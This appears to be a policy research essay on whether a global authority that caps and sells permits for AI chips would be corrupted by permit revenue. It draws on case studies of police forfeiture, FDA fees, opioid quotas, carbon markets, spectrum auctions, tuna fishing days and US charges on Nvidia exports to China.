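Police may gain less from forfeiture than the law lets them keep, because the county that pays most of their budget can reduce its own contribution. *Finders Keepers* (Baicker and Jacobson, 2004) tests whether counties do this, using data on county spending, federal seizures in 48 states in the 1990s, and seizures under state law in Arizona, California, Florida, New York and Pennsylvania.

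For each extra dollar that police seized through the federal programme, counties cut police budgets the following year by $1.55 in the full sample and $1.31 in the five states. The margins of error are wide, and both estimates are compatible with a one-dollar cut. Most of the money seems to have gone to courts and prisons. For seizures under state law, the estimated cut was 25 to 40 cents per dollar seized and was not statistically significant.

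Counties took more when they were short of money. An extra $100 of deficit per resident increased the cut by about 70 cents for each dollar seized under the federal programme.

These results could also arise if police seized more because they expected a smaller budget. To test this, Baicker and Jacobson used the fact that cities spend more on police in mayoral election years. In 52 large cities, an extra dollar of police spending reduced seizures by only about 6 cents, so police seizing more to make up for a smaller budget can explain very little of the federal result.

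Police also seemed to know whether they would really benefit. In states where counties took back relatively little, a rule letting police keep 10 percentage points more of their seizures went with about 17 more drug arrests per 100,000 people, against an average of 446. In the other states it made almost no difference. This part of the study compares states, so other differences between them may have contributed. The published version, Baicker and Jacobson's *Finders keepers* (2007), describes the counties' cuts as only "partially undermining" the incentive. It also reports that heroin prices rose, which suggests that the extra policing made drugs more expensive to supply.

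A secondhand anecdote from the 1980s illustrates how money from seizures can change police work. Police in New York City set up roadblocks on the southbound side of a motorway, where they could catch drug buyers arriving with cash, and left alone the northbound side, where the drugs were.

Other researchers disagree about the size of the effect. Graham and Makowsky's review includes a 2000 study by Mast and colleagues, which found drug arrest rates about 18 percent higher where police could keep the proceeds of seizures. Bishopp and Worrall found no association in 2009, and Kelly and Kole found only weak evidence in 2016. Kantor and colleagues (2017) found a larger effect when they studied a 1984 law that let local police share in federal seizures. In states that had previously restricted what police could keep, where the law mattered most, drug arrests rose by 37 percent. Reported crime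 fell by 17 percent, but road deaths rose by 22 percent, possibly because officers had less time for traffic enforcement.

Together, these studies make it likely that police respond to revenue they can keep, at least in choosing which offences to pursue. The studies don't establish how strong the response is.

The behaviour of counties may matter more for a chip authority than that of police, because member states that pay assessed contributions would be tempted to reduce them as permit income grew. An authority that started with secure funding could depend on permit sales some years later, without anyone having decided that it should. Graham and Makowsky describe police as on a similar "budgetary treadmill", because the revenue they raise each year is built into the next year's budget.

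### Drug approvals, fees and deadlines

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether companies may sell new medicines in the United States. Under a 1992 law, it charges them to review their applications. *Assessing the Impacts of the Prescription Drug User Fee Acts* explains that the FDA received the power to charge fees in return for meeting goals on how quickly it acted.

Reviews then became 50 percent faster, according to Olson's *How Have User Fees Affected the FDA?* The median time to approve a new kind of medicine fell from 19.1 months in 1993 to 8.5 months in 2015, according to POGO, a group that investigates the federal government. Critics see the faster reviews as a sign that the FDA now serves the industry, and FDA officials have said that the fees should benefit the companies that pay them.

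But fees also paid for more reviewers. Carpenter, Chernew and Smith (2003) examined 843 applications submitted between 1977 and 2000. Reviews became 3.3 months shorter for every 100 additional staff, and the amount of money appeared to matter much more than its source. Outsourcing-Pharma's *PDUFA ''has no impact on approval times''* (2003) quotes Carpenter as saying that the effect of staffing was visible several years before the fee law. An FDA with the same staff and no industry money would probably have sped up too.

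Speed is a poor measure of whether the decisions were good. Carpenter and other colleagues later compared the safety of medicines that the FDA approved shortly before a deadline with that of medicines it approved at other times. Insurance Journal's *Riskier Drugs Tied to Faster U.S. Approval, Industry Financing* (2008) reports that medicines in the first group were 5.5 times more likely to be withdrawn from the market and 4.4 times more likely to receive the most serious safety warnings. FDA staff challenged the data. Carpenter and his colleagues corrected some figures but stood by the main finding, and a further study in 2012 supported it.

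Fees supported the review of medicines in both groups, so fees alone can't explain why one group had more safety problems. A rush to meet the deadline is a more likely explanation, though medicines still under review as a deadline approaches may also be harder cases.

The FDA's fees give it little direct reason to approve a bad medicine. A company pays for its application whether or not the FDA approves it. Companies also pay yearly fees on medicines already on sale, but the law sets the total the FDA collects each year, so approving more medicines lowers the fee on each one instead of raising the FDA's income. This is close to the fixed charge in the worked example, where the authority's income did not depend on the cap.

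Fees still give the companies influence when the law comes up for renewal. It expires every five years, with the current version due to end in September 2027, and before each renewal the FDA negotiates its performance goals with the industry. By 2008 companies were paying for more than half of the drug review budget. If Congress let the fees lapse, the FDA would have to dismiss many reviewers, so it can't easily refuse a demand for tighter deadlines. Those deadlines may be the main way that dependence on fees has affected safety.

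A fixed charge on chipmakers could give them the same chance to bargain. If the companies had to agree to renew the charge, they might ask for a minimum number of chips a year, or for a promise to decide within a month whether to raise the cap.

### Oxycodone quotas and the limits of blaming revenue

Al Ramiah and colleagues offer the Drug Enforcement Administration's annual production quotas for controlled drugs as a model for limiting chips. The Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) also charges registration fees to the companies and doctors it regulates. Congress decided in 1992 that these fees should cover the full cost of preventing controlled drugs from reaching the illegal market.

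The limit on oxycodone, a strong opioid painkiller, then rose from about 3.5 tonnes in 1993 to 137.5 tonnes in 2015, a 39-fold increase. Deaths involving prescription opioids roughly quadrupled between 1999 and 2010. The rise in the limit closely followed the new funding rules, but the timing alone doesn't show that fees caused it.

But the fees don't vary with the amount of drugs produced. Under the schedule that took effect in October 2020, a manufacturer pays $3,699 a year for each registration. Doctors, pharmacies and other practitioners, who pay $888 every three years, provide most of the money. A higher oxycodone quota might persuade a few more people to register, but most doctors need a registration anyway to prescribe other controlled drugs. And since the law ties fees to costs, extra registrations should eventually lower the fees rather than leave the agency with more money.

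How the DEA set the quota is a better explanation. The law requires the agency to allow enough production for the country's legitimate medical and scientific needs, for exports and for reserves. It estimated those needs largely from past sales and prescriptions. When companies marketed opioids heavily and doctors prescribed more of them, the estimate of medical need rose, and the quota rose with it instead of restraining demand.

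Officials also had reason to fear setting the quota too low. A shortage would have left patients in pain and produced immediate complaints from doctors, while an excess contributed to addiction that was harder to trace to any one decision. From 2013 the DEA added a 25 percent reserve to guard against shortages. It did not substantially cut most opioid quotas until 2017, and it did so largely by removing that reserve. In 2018 Congress told the agency to estimate how much of each opioid was being diverted to illegal use and to lower the quotas accordingly. In 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general criticised the agency for responding too slowly to the opioid epidemic.

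Some of the 39-fold increase was justified, because doctors had often undertreated severe pain in earlier decades, but few people now defend all of it. The case shows that a cap can fail badly even when the agency earns nothing from raising it.

A chip authority could make the same mistake. If it based each year's cap on what data centres had bought and expected to need, the cap would grow with the AI industry. Removing revenue from the decision would not help much, because companies would still supply the forecasts and a shortage of chips would be easier to see than a gradual increase in danger.

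The FDA depends on a few companies that help negotiate its goals, and there is some evidence that the resulting deadlines harmed safety. The DEA, the other American drug agency, collects fees from so many people that no single one can threaten its budget. The comparison suggests that a regulator's decisions may depend as much on who pays it as on how the payment varies with output.

### A seabed regulator waiting for royalties

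The International Seabed Authority, which has about 170 member states, is perhaps the existing body most like a global chip authority. It regulates mining on the ocean floor beyond national waters, where companies want to collect nodules that contain nickel, cobalt, copper and manganese. The United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea declares the minerals there to be the "common heritage of mankind". The Authority must also protect the marine environment and share the financial benefits of mining among states.

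The Convention originally capped seabed output based on growth in world demand for nickel, mainly to protect the income of countries that mined the metal on land. A 1994 agreement removed the cap before any mining had begun, as part of an effort to bring in industrial states that disliked the Convention's economic rules.

The Authority now relies on contributions from its members and on fees from companies and governments that hold exploration contracts. Under the 1994 agreement, members pay its administrative costs only until it has enough income from other sources, most obviously mining royalties. Proposals for nodules have included a royalty of 2 percent of the metal's value, rising later to 6 percent. The treaty therefore provides for the same change that American counties made for their police, replacing general funding with money that the agency raises itself.

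Greenpeace and other campaign groups argue that the Authority can't judge impartially whether mining is safe if it would receive royalties from that mining. They also object to its voting rules, which could let a mining plan pass even if most members of the governing council oppose it. If the Authority's expert commission recommends a plan, the plan goes ahead unless two thirds of the council votes against it, including a majority in each of the council's groups of states.

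The Authority replies that the Convention makes it responsible for both organising mining and protecting the sea from the effects of mining, and that its member states make the decisions. It adds that the royalties would be for humanity as a whole, with particular attention to developing countries, and that there would be no common environmental rules without an international regulator.

The reply that states decide deals fairly well with the idea that staff might enrich themselves. It is less convincing about the member states, which could have their own conflict of interest. Those that pay contributions would save money once royalties arrived, and those that received a share might come to rely on it.

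There is no direct evidence yet of how royalties would affect the Authority's decisions. When the council's session ended in July 2025, members still had not agreed on rules for commercial mining, so the Authority had no royalties to depend on. Critics say it has readily approved exploration contracts, about 30 of which were in force, but exploration fees are small and flat. Nearly 40 states had by then called for a moratorium or pause on mining. The prospect of royalties was evidently not enough to overcome their doubts, though royalties might have more influence once governments had budgeted for them.

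Competition may put more pressure on the Authority than royalties do. In April 2025 The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, applied to the United States for permission to mine international waters under American law, because the United States never joined the Convention. The Authority loses future income from each company that takes this route, so it has a reason to offer faster approval or lower royalties. A chip authority would face the same pressure if a large producer stayed outside the agreement.

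### How much dependence American courts allow

In *Tumey v. Ohio* (1927), the US Supreme Court overturned a conviction because the judge had a financial interest in convicting. The judge, a village mayor, had tried a man for possessing alcohol during Prohibition and fined him $100. The mayor earned $12 from the conviction and would have received nothing for an acquittal. The village also kept part of the fines. The Court ruled that a procedure is unfair if it offers a "possible temptation to the average man as a judge" to favour one side. The defendant did not have to prove that the mayor had given in to that temptation.

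In *Ward v. Village of Monroeville* (1972), the Court applied this test to a mayor who gained nothing personally. His court's fines, fees and costs provided about 37 to 51 percent of the village's annual revenue from 1964 to 1968. The Court held that a mayor responsible for the village's finances might want to keep that income high, and that the chance of a new trial before another judge did not make the first one fair. In *Dugan v. Ohio* (1928), it had allowed a mayor to act as judge because he had a fixed salary and little control over the town's finances.

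*Marshall v. Jerrico* (1980) set a looser standard for officials who bring cases but don't decide them. A Labor Department official sought $103,000 in penalties from Jerrico, a restaurant company, for child labour violations. An independent judge reduced the sum to $18,500. The penalties went towards the agency's enforcement costs, so Jerrico argued that the official had a reason to ask for too much.

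The Court disagreed. It noted that these penalties made up less than 1 percent of the agency's budget, that no official's salary depended on them, and that the agency returned more unspent money to the Treasury than it collected in penalties. It also held that people who prosecute need not be as neutral as judges. But it did not rule out that a stronger financial interest could make even a prosecution unfair.

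The Supreme Court has never said where between 1 percent and 37 percent a judge's temptation becomes too great, so lower courts have had to decide. In New Orleans, criminal court judges charged defendants fees that went into a fund for the court's expenses. Makowsky and colleagues say those expenses included carpeting and extra health insurance for the judges. A federal appeals court ruled in 2019 that the judges had an unconstitutional conflict of interest when they decided whether defendants could afford to pay.

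None of these rulings would bind an international chip authority, and American courts would probably treat setting a cap as making a general rule rather than judging a case. Still, an authority that chose the cap and relied on permit sales for half its budget would be in much the same position as the mayor of Monroeville, while one that got less than 1 percent of its budget from permit sales would be closer to the Labor Department.

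The rule that nobody has to prove actual bias would suit a chip cap, because outsiders could rarely prove that money caused distortions as small as those in the worked example.

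## What happens when a government sells rights under a cap it also sets?

A chip authority that auctioned permits would decide how many exist and then sell them, whereas police departments and drug regulators collect money for enforcing rules or reviewing products. Governments already set and sell limited rights in this way, including permits to emit carbon dioxide, licences to use radio frequencies and days of tuna fishing. They could sometimes earn more by changing the quantity, so we can check whether they changed it, and why.

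### Europe's "one-time" sale of carbon allowances

The European Union (EU) caps the carbon dioxide that power stations, factories, airlines and ships may emit, and companies must hand in one allowance for each tonne they emit. The European Commission proposes how many allowances there will be, and the European Parliament and the member governments decide. Those governments also receive most of the revenue from auctioning the allowances, so they vote on the supply of what they sell.

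When companies have built up a large surplus of allowances, the EU's Market Stability Reserve holds back part of the coming auctions, and it releases allowances again when the surplus is small. Since 2023 the EU has permanently cancelled any allowances in the reserve above a threshold, currently 400 million. BNN Bloomberg's *EU Agrees to Tap Carbon Market for €20 Billion in Energy Pivot* put the reserve at 2.6 billion unsold allowances at the end of 2021, worth more than €200 billion at 2022 prices.

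In May 2022, after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the Commission proposed selling some of that stock to raise €20 billion for REPowerEU, its plan to end the EU's reliance on Russian fossil fuels. It may also have wanted to satisfy eastern member states that were calling for cheaper allowances, according to a comment in Eurasia Review's *EU Ministers Back €20 Billion Plan To Ditch Russian Fossil Fuels*.

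Frans Timmermans, then the EU's climate chief, said that the number of allowances on the market in 2030 would still fit the climate target. Sandbag's *RePowerEU* (2022), an analysis by a climate think tank, pointed out that the sale could raise extra money over the decade only if it loosened the cap. If the reserve later took back all the extra allowances, governments would lose at future auctions what they had gained at the early ones. In Sandbag's year-by-year scenario, the reserve released 250 million allowances and later reabsorbed about 105 million more than it otherwise would have. That left about 145 million extra allowances, each permitting another tonne of emissions.

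Allowances had recently traded at €100, and the price fell to €79 after the announcement. Other news was also moving the market, so the proposal may not have caused all of the drop. A fixed revenue target makes any drop worse, because the government has to sell more allowances as the price falls, and the extra sales push the price down further. Raising €20 billion takes 200 million allowances at €100 each, 250 million at €80 and 333 million at €60.

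Member governments and the Parliament both preferred other sources of money. According to Agence Europe's *MEPs approve Peter Liese’s draft opinion on financing REPowerEU from ETS revenues*, the Parliament first wanted to raise the full €20 billion by bringing forward auctions planned for 2027 to 2030. The final law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/435* (2023), raised €8 billion this way. The other €12 billion came from allowances set aside for the Innovation Fund, which supports clean technology. The reserve contributed only 27 million allowances, which went to replenish the Innovation Fund instead of being cancelled.

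The Innovation Fund may have been an easy target because few people depended on it yet. Even by June 2025 it had paid projects only €331.8 million of an estimated €40 billion budget for the decade, according to the European Court of Auditors' *Innovation Fund* (2026).

The EU had to sell more allowances than the price at the time of the deal implied. At that price, €88.64, raising €8 billion would have taken about 90 million allowances. The EU ended up selling 111.5 million to raise that amount, as the European Commission's *Suspension of auctioning of Member States Recovery and Resilience Facility allowances* (2026) reports, at an average of about €72. The Commission also adjusted the quantity along the way to meet the revenue target. It set the number for 2026 at 93.28 million after considering the revenue so far, recent prices and the time left, according to its *Revised 2025 and 2026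 EU ETS auction calendars published* (2025).

Once prices recovered, the revenue target could be met by selling fewer allowances. The €8 billion sale ended on 22 June 2026 and the €12 billion sale on 13 July, ahead of the 31 August deadline. Breilean and Gupte (2026) report that ending the first sale in June alone removed 11.4 million allowances from that year's auctions.

At an average price of €72, raising the full €20 billion would have required selling roughly 280 million allowances. Only the 27 million from the reserve clearly added to the total that companies can ever use, while the rest were mostly sales brought forward from later years. The sale was openly meant to raise revenue, and it did change the quantity of allowances, but political resistance kept the permanent increase far below the 145 million in Sandbag's scenario.

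### After the first sale

The regulation described the sale as "an extraordinary and one-time measure". In 2026 the EU added another 40 million allowances to the year's auctions, this time for a fund that supports vulnerable households. The Commission also proposed an "Investment Booster" that would use 400 million allowances, worth about €30 billion, from existing reserves to help industry cut emissions. Bloomberg's *EU Designs €30 Billion Carbon Market Tool to Avoid Permit Deluge* (2026) reports that officials planned to spread out the sales to avoid depressing the price.

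A broader proposal from July 2026 would loosen the cap itself, which is currently due to approach zero around 2039. Graichen, Gores and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Out of balance* that the proposal would delay this until 2048, and note that the additional auctions would raise more revenue but weaken the carbon price.

Under one part of the proposal, the Commission would issue allowances specifically to raise money. It would auction 250 million on top of the cap and spend the proceeds on removing an equal amount of carbon dioxide from the air. In the Commission's modelling, capturing a tonne directly from the air costs €251 to €518 between 2030 and 2040, while an allowance sold for about €81 in June 2026. Capturing carbon from burning plant matter costs less, at €148 to €171 a tonne, but still far more than one allowance would raise. Graichen and colleagues therefore warn that the removals,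 unlike the extra allowances, are not certain.

Revenue is probably not the main reason for the slower cap, though. The Commission presented the reform as relief for industry, and Carbon Brief's *What the EU’s carbon market review means for climate action* describes it as more business-friendly. Industry was also the main concern in a dispute over the reserve. In April 2026, the Commission proposed to stop cancelling allowances. CE Delft's *Revision of the EU ETS Market Stability Reserve* (2026) estimated that this would add about 400 million tonnes of emissions. In October, negotiators for the Parliament and the member governments provisionally agreed to keep cancelling allowances, but only those above 700 million in the reserve (Kefeli, 2026, *EU agrees to raise ETS market stability reserve allowance threshold*). The stated purpose was to avoid shortages after the mid-2030s. Still, in a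 crisis, a future government could sell any allowances that had not been cancelled.

### California tightens while it needs the money

California has a similar carbon market, which covers roughly 80 percent of the state's emissions. The legislature sets the climate targets and decides how to spend the auction proceeds. The California Air Resources Board (CARB) sets the number of allowances for each year. The state's share of the proceeds goes into the Greenhouse Gas Reduction Fund, which has received more than $35.4 billion since the programme began, according to CARB's *Summary of Comments and Agency Response*.

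A 2025 law promised $1 billion a year from this fund to the state's high-speed railway and fixed sums to affordable housing, public transport, wildfire prevention and drinking water. The state's Legislative Analyst's Office estimated that paying for everything would take about $4.3 billion a year. The May 2026 auction raised roughly $770 million, according to E&E News' *California carbon market rises slightly before pivotal CARB vote*. Four auctions a year at that level would raise about $3.1 billion. Closing the gap without selling more allowances would require the price to rise from $28.81 to about $40.

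California therefore had a clear need for money when CARB revised its rules in 2026, and it reduced the number of allowances. The new rules take 118 million out of the annual budgets for 2027 to 2030, so the cap falls by 11 percent a year for the rest of the decade. CARB's explanation, as ICAP reports it, was that an updated inventory of emissions showed the earlier budgets to be too high. (Removing allowances from annual budgets need not destroy them, and critics of an intermediate draft complained that it no longer retired them.)

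California may not have had to choose between the climate and revenue. If the state sells 11 percent fewer allowances, its revenue stays the same as long as the price rises by about 12 percent. Demand was also weak. The auction before May's settled at the state's minimum price, and May's price was only 87 cents above it. In those conditions the state loses little revenue by offering fewer allowances, since some of them might not have sold anyway. A better test of whether California puts the climate ahead of revenue would be a year in which the climate target required a cut that clearly reduced revenue.

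Money had a more visible effect on who received the allowances. CARB announced that the rules would provide $10 billion for credits on electricity bills and keep an estimated $8 billion for the Greenhouse Gas Reduction Fund, so it clearly had the fund's income in mind. The fixed spending promises are also very new, so the state's dependence on auction revenue may not begin to affect the cap until the railway and the housing programmes have built their plans around that revenue.

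### Radio spectrum and selling too little

The worry with carbon is that governments will sell too many permits, whereas with radio spectrum it is that they will sell too few licences. Governments decide which frequencies mobile phone companies may use and how many companies get licences, and many sell those licences at auction. The US Congress authorised such auctions in 1993 mainly because the government needed revenue and the previous way of assigning licences had stopped working, according to the Technology Policy Institute's *Beauty Contests to Auctions* (2024).

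A government auctioning radio spectrum can push up bids by releasing fewer frequencies, setting a high minimum price, or limiting the number of companies in the market. A company with few competitors can charge its customers more, so it will pay more for its licence. Hazlett and Muñoz (2006), in *A Welfare Analysis of Spectrum Allocation Policies*, observed that people called the expensive auctions in Germany and the United Kingdom successful and the cheaper ones in Switzerland and the Netherlands "fiascoes". They argued that auction revenue is a poor measure of success.

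Revenue from spectrum licences is mostly a transfer from companies and their customers to the treasury. It benefits the country as a whole only because the government can then collect less in taxes, which do some economic damage. If raising a dollar in tax does 30 cents of damage, another $1 billion at auction is worth $300 million to the country. But withholding spectrum destroys value. With fewer frequencies, a company needs more masts to carry the same traffic, so prices rise and people give up calls and data that were worth more to them than they cost to provide.

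*A welfare analysis of spectrum allocation policies* (Hazlett and Muñoz, 2009) compared 28 national mobile phone markets and found that the benefits of releasing more spectrum and of more competition generally outweighed the gains from selling licences. *What Really Matters in Spectrum Allocation Design* (Hazlett, Muñoz and Avanzini, 2011) likewise concluded that consumers' gains come overwhelmingly from phone services rather than auction receipts.

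These studies show that withholding spectrum is costly, but not how often governments do it for money. Spectrum can also be unavailable because broadcasters and armed forces already use many frequencies, and moving them takes years. India is a clearer example of a high price keeping spectrum out of use. In 2016 it set the minimum price for a valuable band so high that nobody bid. The band went unsold again in 2021, and India sold part of it in 2022 only after reducing the price.

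Unlike chips, spectrum does not become dangerous when governments release more of it, so the spectrum case is relevant mainly if the safety-based cap is looser than the cap that would raise the most revenue. But the point about competition applies at any cap. An authority could raise bids for chip permits without changing their number by selling them all to one or two AI companies, which would pay more to have few rivals. This would make control over AI much more concentrated, even though the number of chips would be as safe as before.

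### Fishing days in the Pacific

The Parties to the Nauru Agreement are eight Pacific island states that sell access to some of the world's richest tuna waters: the Federated States of Micronesia, Kiribati, the Marshall Islands, Nauru, Palau, Papua New Guinea, Solomon Islands and Tuvalu. Tokelau, a territory of New Zealand, also takes part. Fisheries provide 70 to 80 percent of national revenue for some of them, according to *How Pacific Island nations built one of the world’s largest sustainable tuna* (Griffin 2024). Colonial governments in Southeast Asia got a smaller share of their revenue from opium.

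The members jointly limit how many days a year large net-fishing vessels may spend in their waters, and divide the days among themselves. Each member sells its days, mostly to foreign fleets, and keeps the money. By 2016 the minimum price was $8,000 a day. The members said the scheme had increased their revenue by more than 500 percent in six years, according to Saving Seafood's *PNA Tuna Fishing Nations Agree to Keep Vessel Day Managment Scheme* (2016). Transform Aqorau, who had led the members' joint office, said in the Devpolicy Blog's *Pacific tuna fisheries* (2016) that the increase came mostly from demand for days and not from larger catches.

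The members based the original limit on the amount of fishing in 2004 rather than on what would maximise revenue, in line with a conservation measure agreed by the wider regional fisheries commission (WCPFC). The limit was fairly loose at first. Fleets used 34,191 of the 36,624 days available in 2009, according to figures submitted to the commission. American vessels, which fished under a separate treaty without a firm limit, used 7,447 days against a nominal 3,004. The total stayed within the limit only because members left many of their own days unused.

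The tuna stocks are healthy. Scientists at the Pacific Community, a regional research organisation, estimated in 2022 that the spawning stock of skipjack, the main species in the catch, was about half of what it would be without fishing. In the region, a stock below 20 percent of that unfished level counts as overfished. Assessments in 2023 found that yellowfin and bigeye were not overfished either. The scheme probably deserves only part of the credit, because skipjack breed quickly and the regional commission has its own rules.

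A limit on days also does not fully control how many fish are caught. Better boats and floating devices that attract fish allow a crew to catch more in a day. The members profit because they can charge more for a more productive day. A chip cap would have the same weakness. If designers doubled the computing power of each chip, permits would become more valuable while the cap became less safe, so the authority would have no financial reason to lower the cap.

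### How a stake can hold a coalition together

The tuna scheme is the best argument for letting governments profit from a cap. If each island state had dealt with the foreign fleets alone, the fleets could have moved to a neighbour's waters whenever one state asked for too much. The members jointly limited fishing days, which made access scarce and gave them a valuable asset to protect. In 2016 they agreed unanimously to keep the scheme. Each member also has a reason to object if a neighbour sells too many days, because the extra days lower the price of its own.

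A chip cap would need committed governments, because its benefits would be spread across everyone in the world and few people would lobby for it. Permit revenue would give governments a reason to stay in the agreement and pay for inspections. Something similar may have happened in California, which extended its carbon market in 2017 and 2025 while spending the proceeds on popular programmes, although its legislators also had other reasons to renew it.

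Sharing the permit revenue does not stop individual states from cheating. Suppose ten states share the permits equally in the worked example, with a cap of 8 million chips. Each sells 800,000 permits at $40,000 and earns $32 billion a year. If one of them secretly sells another million, the permit price drops to $35,000. The cheating state's income rises to $63 billion, and the other nine lose $4 billion each. The cheating state gains far more than any other state loses, so the agreement still needs inspectors. The other nine have a reason to fund them, because together they would lose $36 billion a year from the cheating.

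### Why the safe limit pays in a fishery

Members who defend a limit because it earns them money will defend whichever limit earns the most, so their support helps safety only if that limit is close to the safe one. In a fishery the two are usually close, because overfishing reduces catches and so makes each fishing day less valuable.

In an invented example, a vessel catches 40 tonnes of tuna a day when almost nobody else is fishing. Its daily catch falls by 0.4 tonnes for every thousand days that all vessels combined fish in a year. Tuna sells for $1,500 a tonne, and running a vessel costs $24,000 a day. Once the stock has adjusted to the amount of fishing, the results are as follows.

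| Days allowed | Total catch (tonnes) | Most a fleet would pay per day | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 640,000 | $24,000 | $480 million |
| 30,000 | 840,000 | $18,000 | $540 million |
| 40,000 | 960,000 | $12,000 | $480 million |
| 50,000 | 1,000,000 | $6,000 | $300 million |
| 60,000 | 960,000 | $0 | $0 |

*Invented example.*

The largest sustainable catch comes at 50,000 days, but revenue peaks at 30,000. In this model, the limit that raises the most revenue always leaves more fish in the sea than the limit that produces the largest catch, because fishing costs money and a bigger stock makes each day more productive. The economist H. Scott Gordon set out the basic reasoning in 1954, but it assumes a patient seller. A government that needs cash this year can sell too many days and leave its successors with a smaller stock. Colin Clark showed in 1973 that if a species breeds slowly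 enough, an impatient owner may profit by fishing it to extinction.

A government can abandon a protection that loses it money, as Kiribati did while staying in the fishing scheme that earned it revenue. In 2015 it closed the Phoenix Islands Protected Area, about 408,000 square kilometres of ocean, to commercial fishing. In 2021 the government announced that it would reopen the area. According to Saving Seafood's *Kiribati moves to open Phoenix Islands Protected Area to fishing* (2021), the government said the closure had reduced demand for its fishing permits by 8 percent, had cost it roughly $60 million to $140 million, and could affect its future share of fishing days.

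### Would AI chips meet the condition?

Chips lack the feedback that protects the tuna. Selling too many permits lowers their price whether the chips are dangerous or harmless. The danger would fall mostly on people outside the authority, and it might not appear until a catastrophe. A smaller accident could reduce revenue if it frightened customers or led governments to impose a halt. An authority that expected this would have some financial reason to be careful, but a weak one if officials thought such an accident unlikely or far off.

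The chip cap that raises the most revenue could still happen to be close to the safe one. If the safe cap in the worked example were 7 million chips, members would give up only $5 billion a year by accepting it, compared with $80 billion at 4 million, so they would probably still support the agreement.

A stake would therefore be most useful early on, while cuts still raise revenue. Those first cuts may also be the hardest to win, because no government yet benefits from the cap. But if better algorithms kept lowering the safe level, governments that had joined for the money would start to resist further cuts. The tuna scheme has less of this problem, because a shrinking stock makes each fishing day less productive and so also lowers the limit that raises the most revenue.

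Of the markets described here, the EU's carbon market comes closest to this situation, since its cap is due to fall almost to zero. Institut Montaigne's *More Allowances, More Revenue* argues that governments should therefore treat carbon revenue as temporary and should not issue more allowances to increase it. European governments have never had to give up this much revenue to keep to a cap. The Commission now wants to delay that loss by nine years, mostly to help industry, and member governments that now rely on the auctions have little financial reason to object.

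## Does money from AI hardware already sway governments?

Two American governments already earn money from AI hardware that they also regulate, though no government auctions the right to make AI chips. The federal government has charged Nvidia for permission to sell chips to China, but it hardly needs the money. Loudoun County in Virginia decides whether companies may build more data centres, the buildings that house such chips. It gets almost 40 percent of its tax revenue from data centres and would struggle without that money.

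### From a ban to a 15 percent share

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, to slow China's military and AI development. Nvidia designed a weaker chip, the H20, to stay within the limits. On 9 April 2025 the government told the company that it also needed a licence to sell the H20 in China, which in practice stopped the sales. Nvidia (2025) reported a $4.5 billion charge for unsold chips and purchase commitments.

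In July 2025 Nvidia and AMD announced that Washington would let them resume selling the H20 and AMD's MI308. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked the change to a trade agreement on rare-earth magnets, which American manufacturers buy from China. On 11 August President Trump confirmed that the two companies would give the government 15 percent of their revenue from these sales. He had wanted 20 percent, according to the Associated Press's *‘We negotiated a little deal’* (2025), but Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, bargained him down.

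Later that month, Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, said that officials had expressed an "expectation" of 15 percent but had published no regulation requiring it (Fortune, 2025). The government granted licences in August, but Nvidia's *Management's Discussion and Analysis of Financial Condition and Results of Operations* reports only about $60 million in H20 revenue under them, so a 15 percent share would be about $9 million.

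### Why the charge became a tariff

The US Constitution provides that "No Tax or Duty shall be laid on Articles exported from any State". The Supreme Court has enforced this strictly, and in 1998 it struck down a port charge on exports because the charge depended on the cargo's value rather than the exporter's use of the port. A genuine fee for a service would have been lawful. A 15 percent share of revenue also depends on value, and Reason's *U.S. Revenue Grab on Chip Exports Raises Legal, Economic Alarms* argued that the deal was effectively an export tax. The government could have replied that Nvidia's chips come from Taiwan, so a chip shipped straight to China is not exported from any state.

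That reply would not have dealt with the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which prohibits fees for export licence applications. Officials might have said they were charging for the sale, not the application. But the companies were paying to get licences, which is hard to distinguish from paying a licence fee.

In December 2025 Trump said he would let Nvidia sell the H200, a much more powerful chip, to approved Chinese customers. The Commerce Department had refused such sales by default, but in January 2026 it began to judge each application separately. Among the conditions listed in Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China*, shipments to China and Macau could not exceed half the quantity shipped to American customers, and the chips had to be independently tested in the United States. Because of the testing, the chips travel from Taiwan to the United States,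 where they incur a 25 percent tariff, before going to China. The Constitution allows taxes on imports, so this tariff is easier to defend than the 15 percent share.

Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, says the government used the tariff to get around the law. In December 2026 he described closed-door testimony by Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter. Tom's Hardware's *Congressman accuses Nvidia, Trump of violating constitutional restrictions on GPU export fees* reports his account that Trump first wanted 50 percent of the profits on the H200. The New Republic's *Nvidia’s Top Lawyer Confirms Trump Put Our National Security for Sale* quotes Meeks as saying that Teter had warned Nvidia it could not legally just hand over profits, and that the administration then devised the tariff as a "workaround".

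Meeks is a political opponent of the president and was summarising private testimony, so the details may be incomplete. His account fits the chips' odd detour through the United States, although another reason may also be that officials trust tests on American soil more. A court could still decide that a tariff on chips that enter the country only to leave again is really an export tax. Nvidia would be the obvious company to bring that case, but it depends on the same government for its licences.

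### What Nvidia sold and what the government earned

By 11 May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved the sale of 879,868 H200s and comparable AMD chips to companies with Chinese ties (Huamani and Rugaber, 2026, *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports*). But in July Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had arrived in China (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). Nvidia (2026) said this was because the Chinese government had restricted the sales.

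Sales then rose to $2.4 billion in the quarter ending 25 October. On 17 November Kress, by then interim chief executive, announced that Nvidia had stopped these shipments. She gave no reason, according to CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips*, but the company's China business was under heavy scrutiny.

No official total for the charges appears to be public, but Nvidia's sales give a rough idea of their size.

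| Period | Licensed sales to China | Rate | Government's share at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 to January 2026 (H20) | About $60 million | 15% | About $9 million |
| Quarter to 26 July 2026 | Under $890 million | 25% | Under $223 million |
| Quarter to 25 October 2026 | $2.4 billion | 25% | $600 million |

*Calculated from Nvidia's reported sales, assuming that the tariff applied to the full sale price of every chip.*

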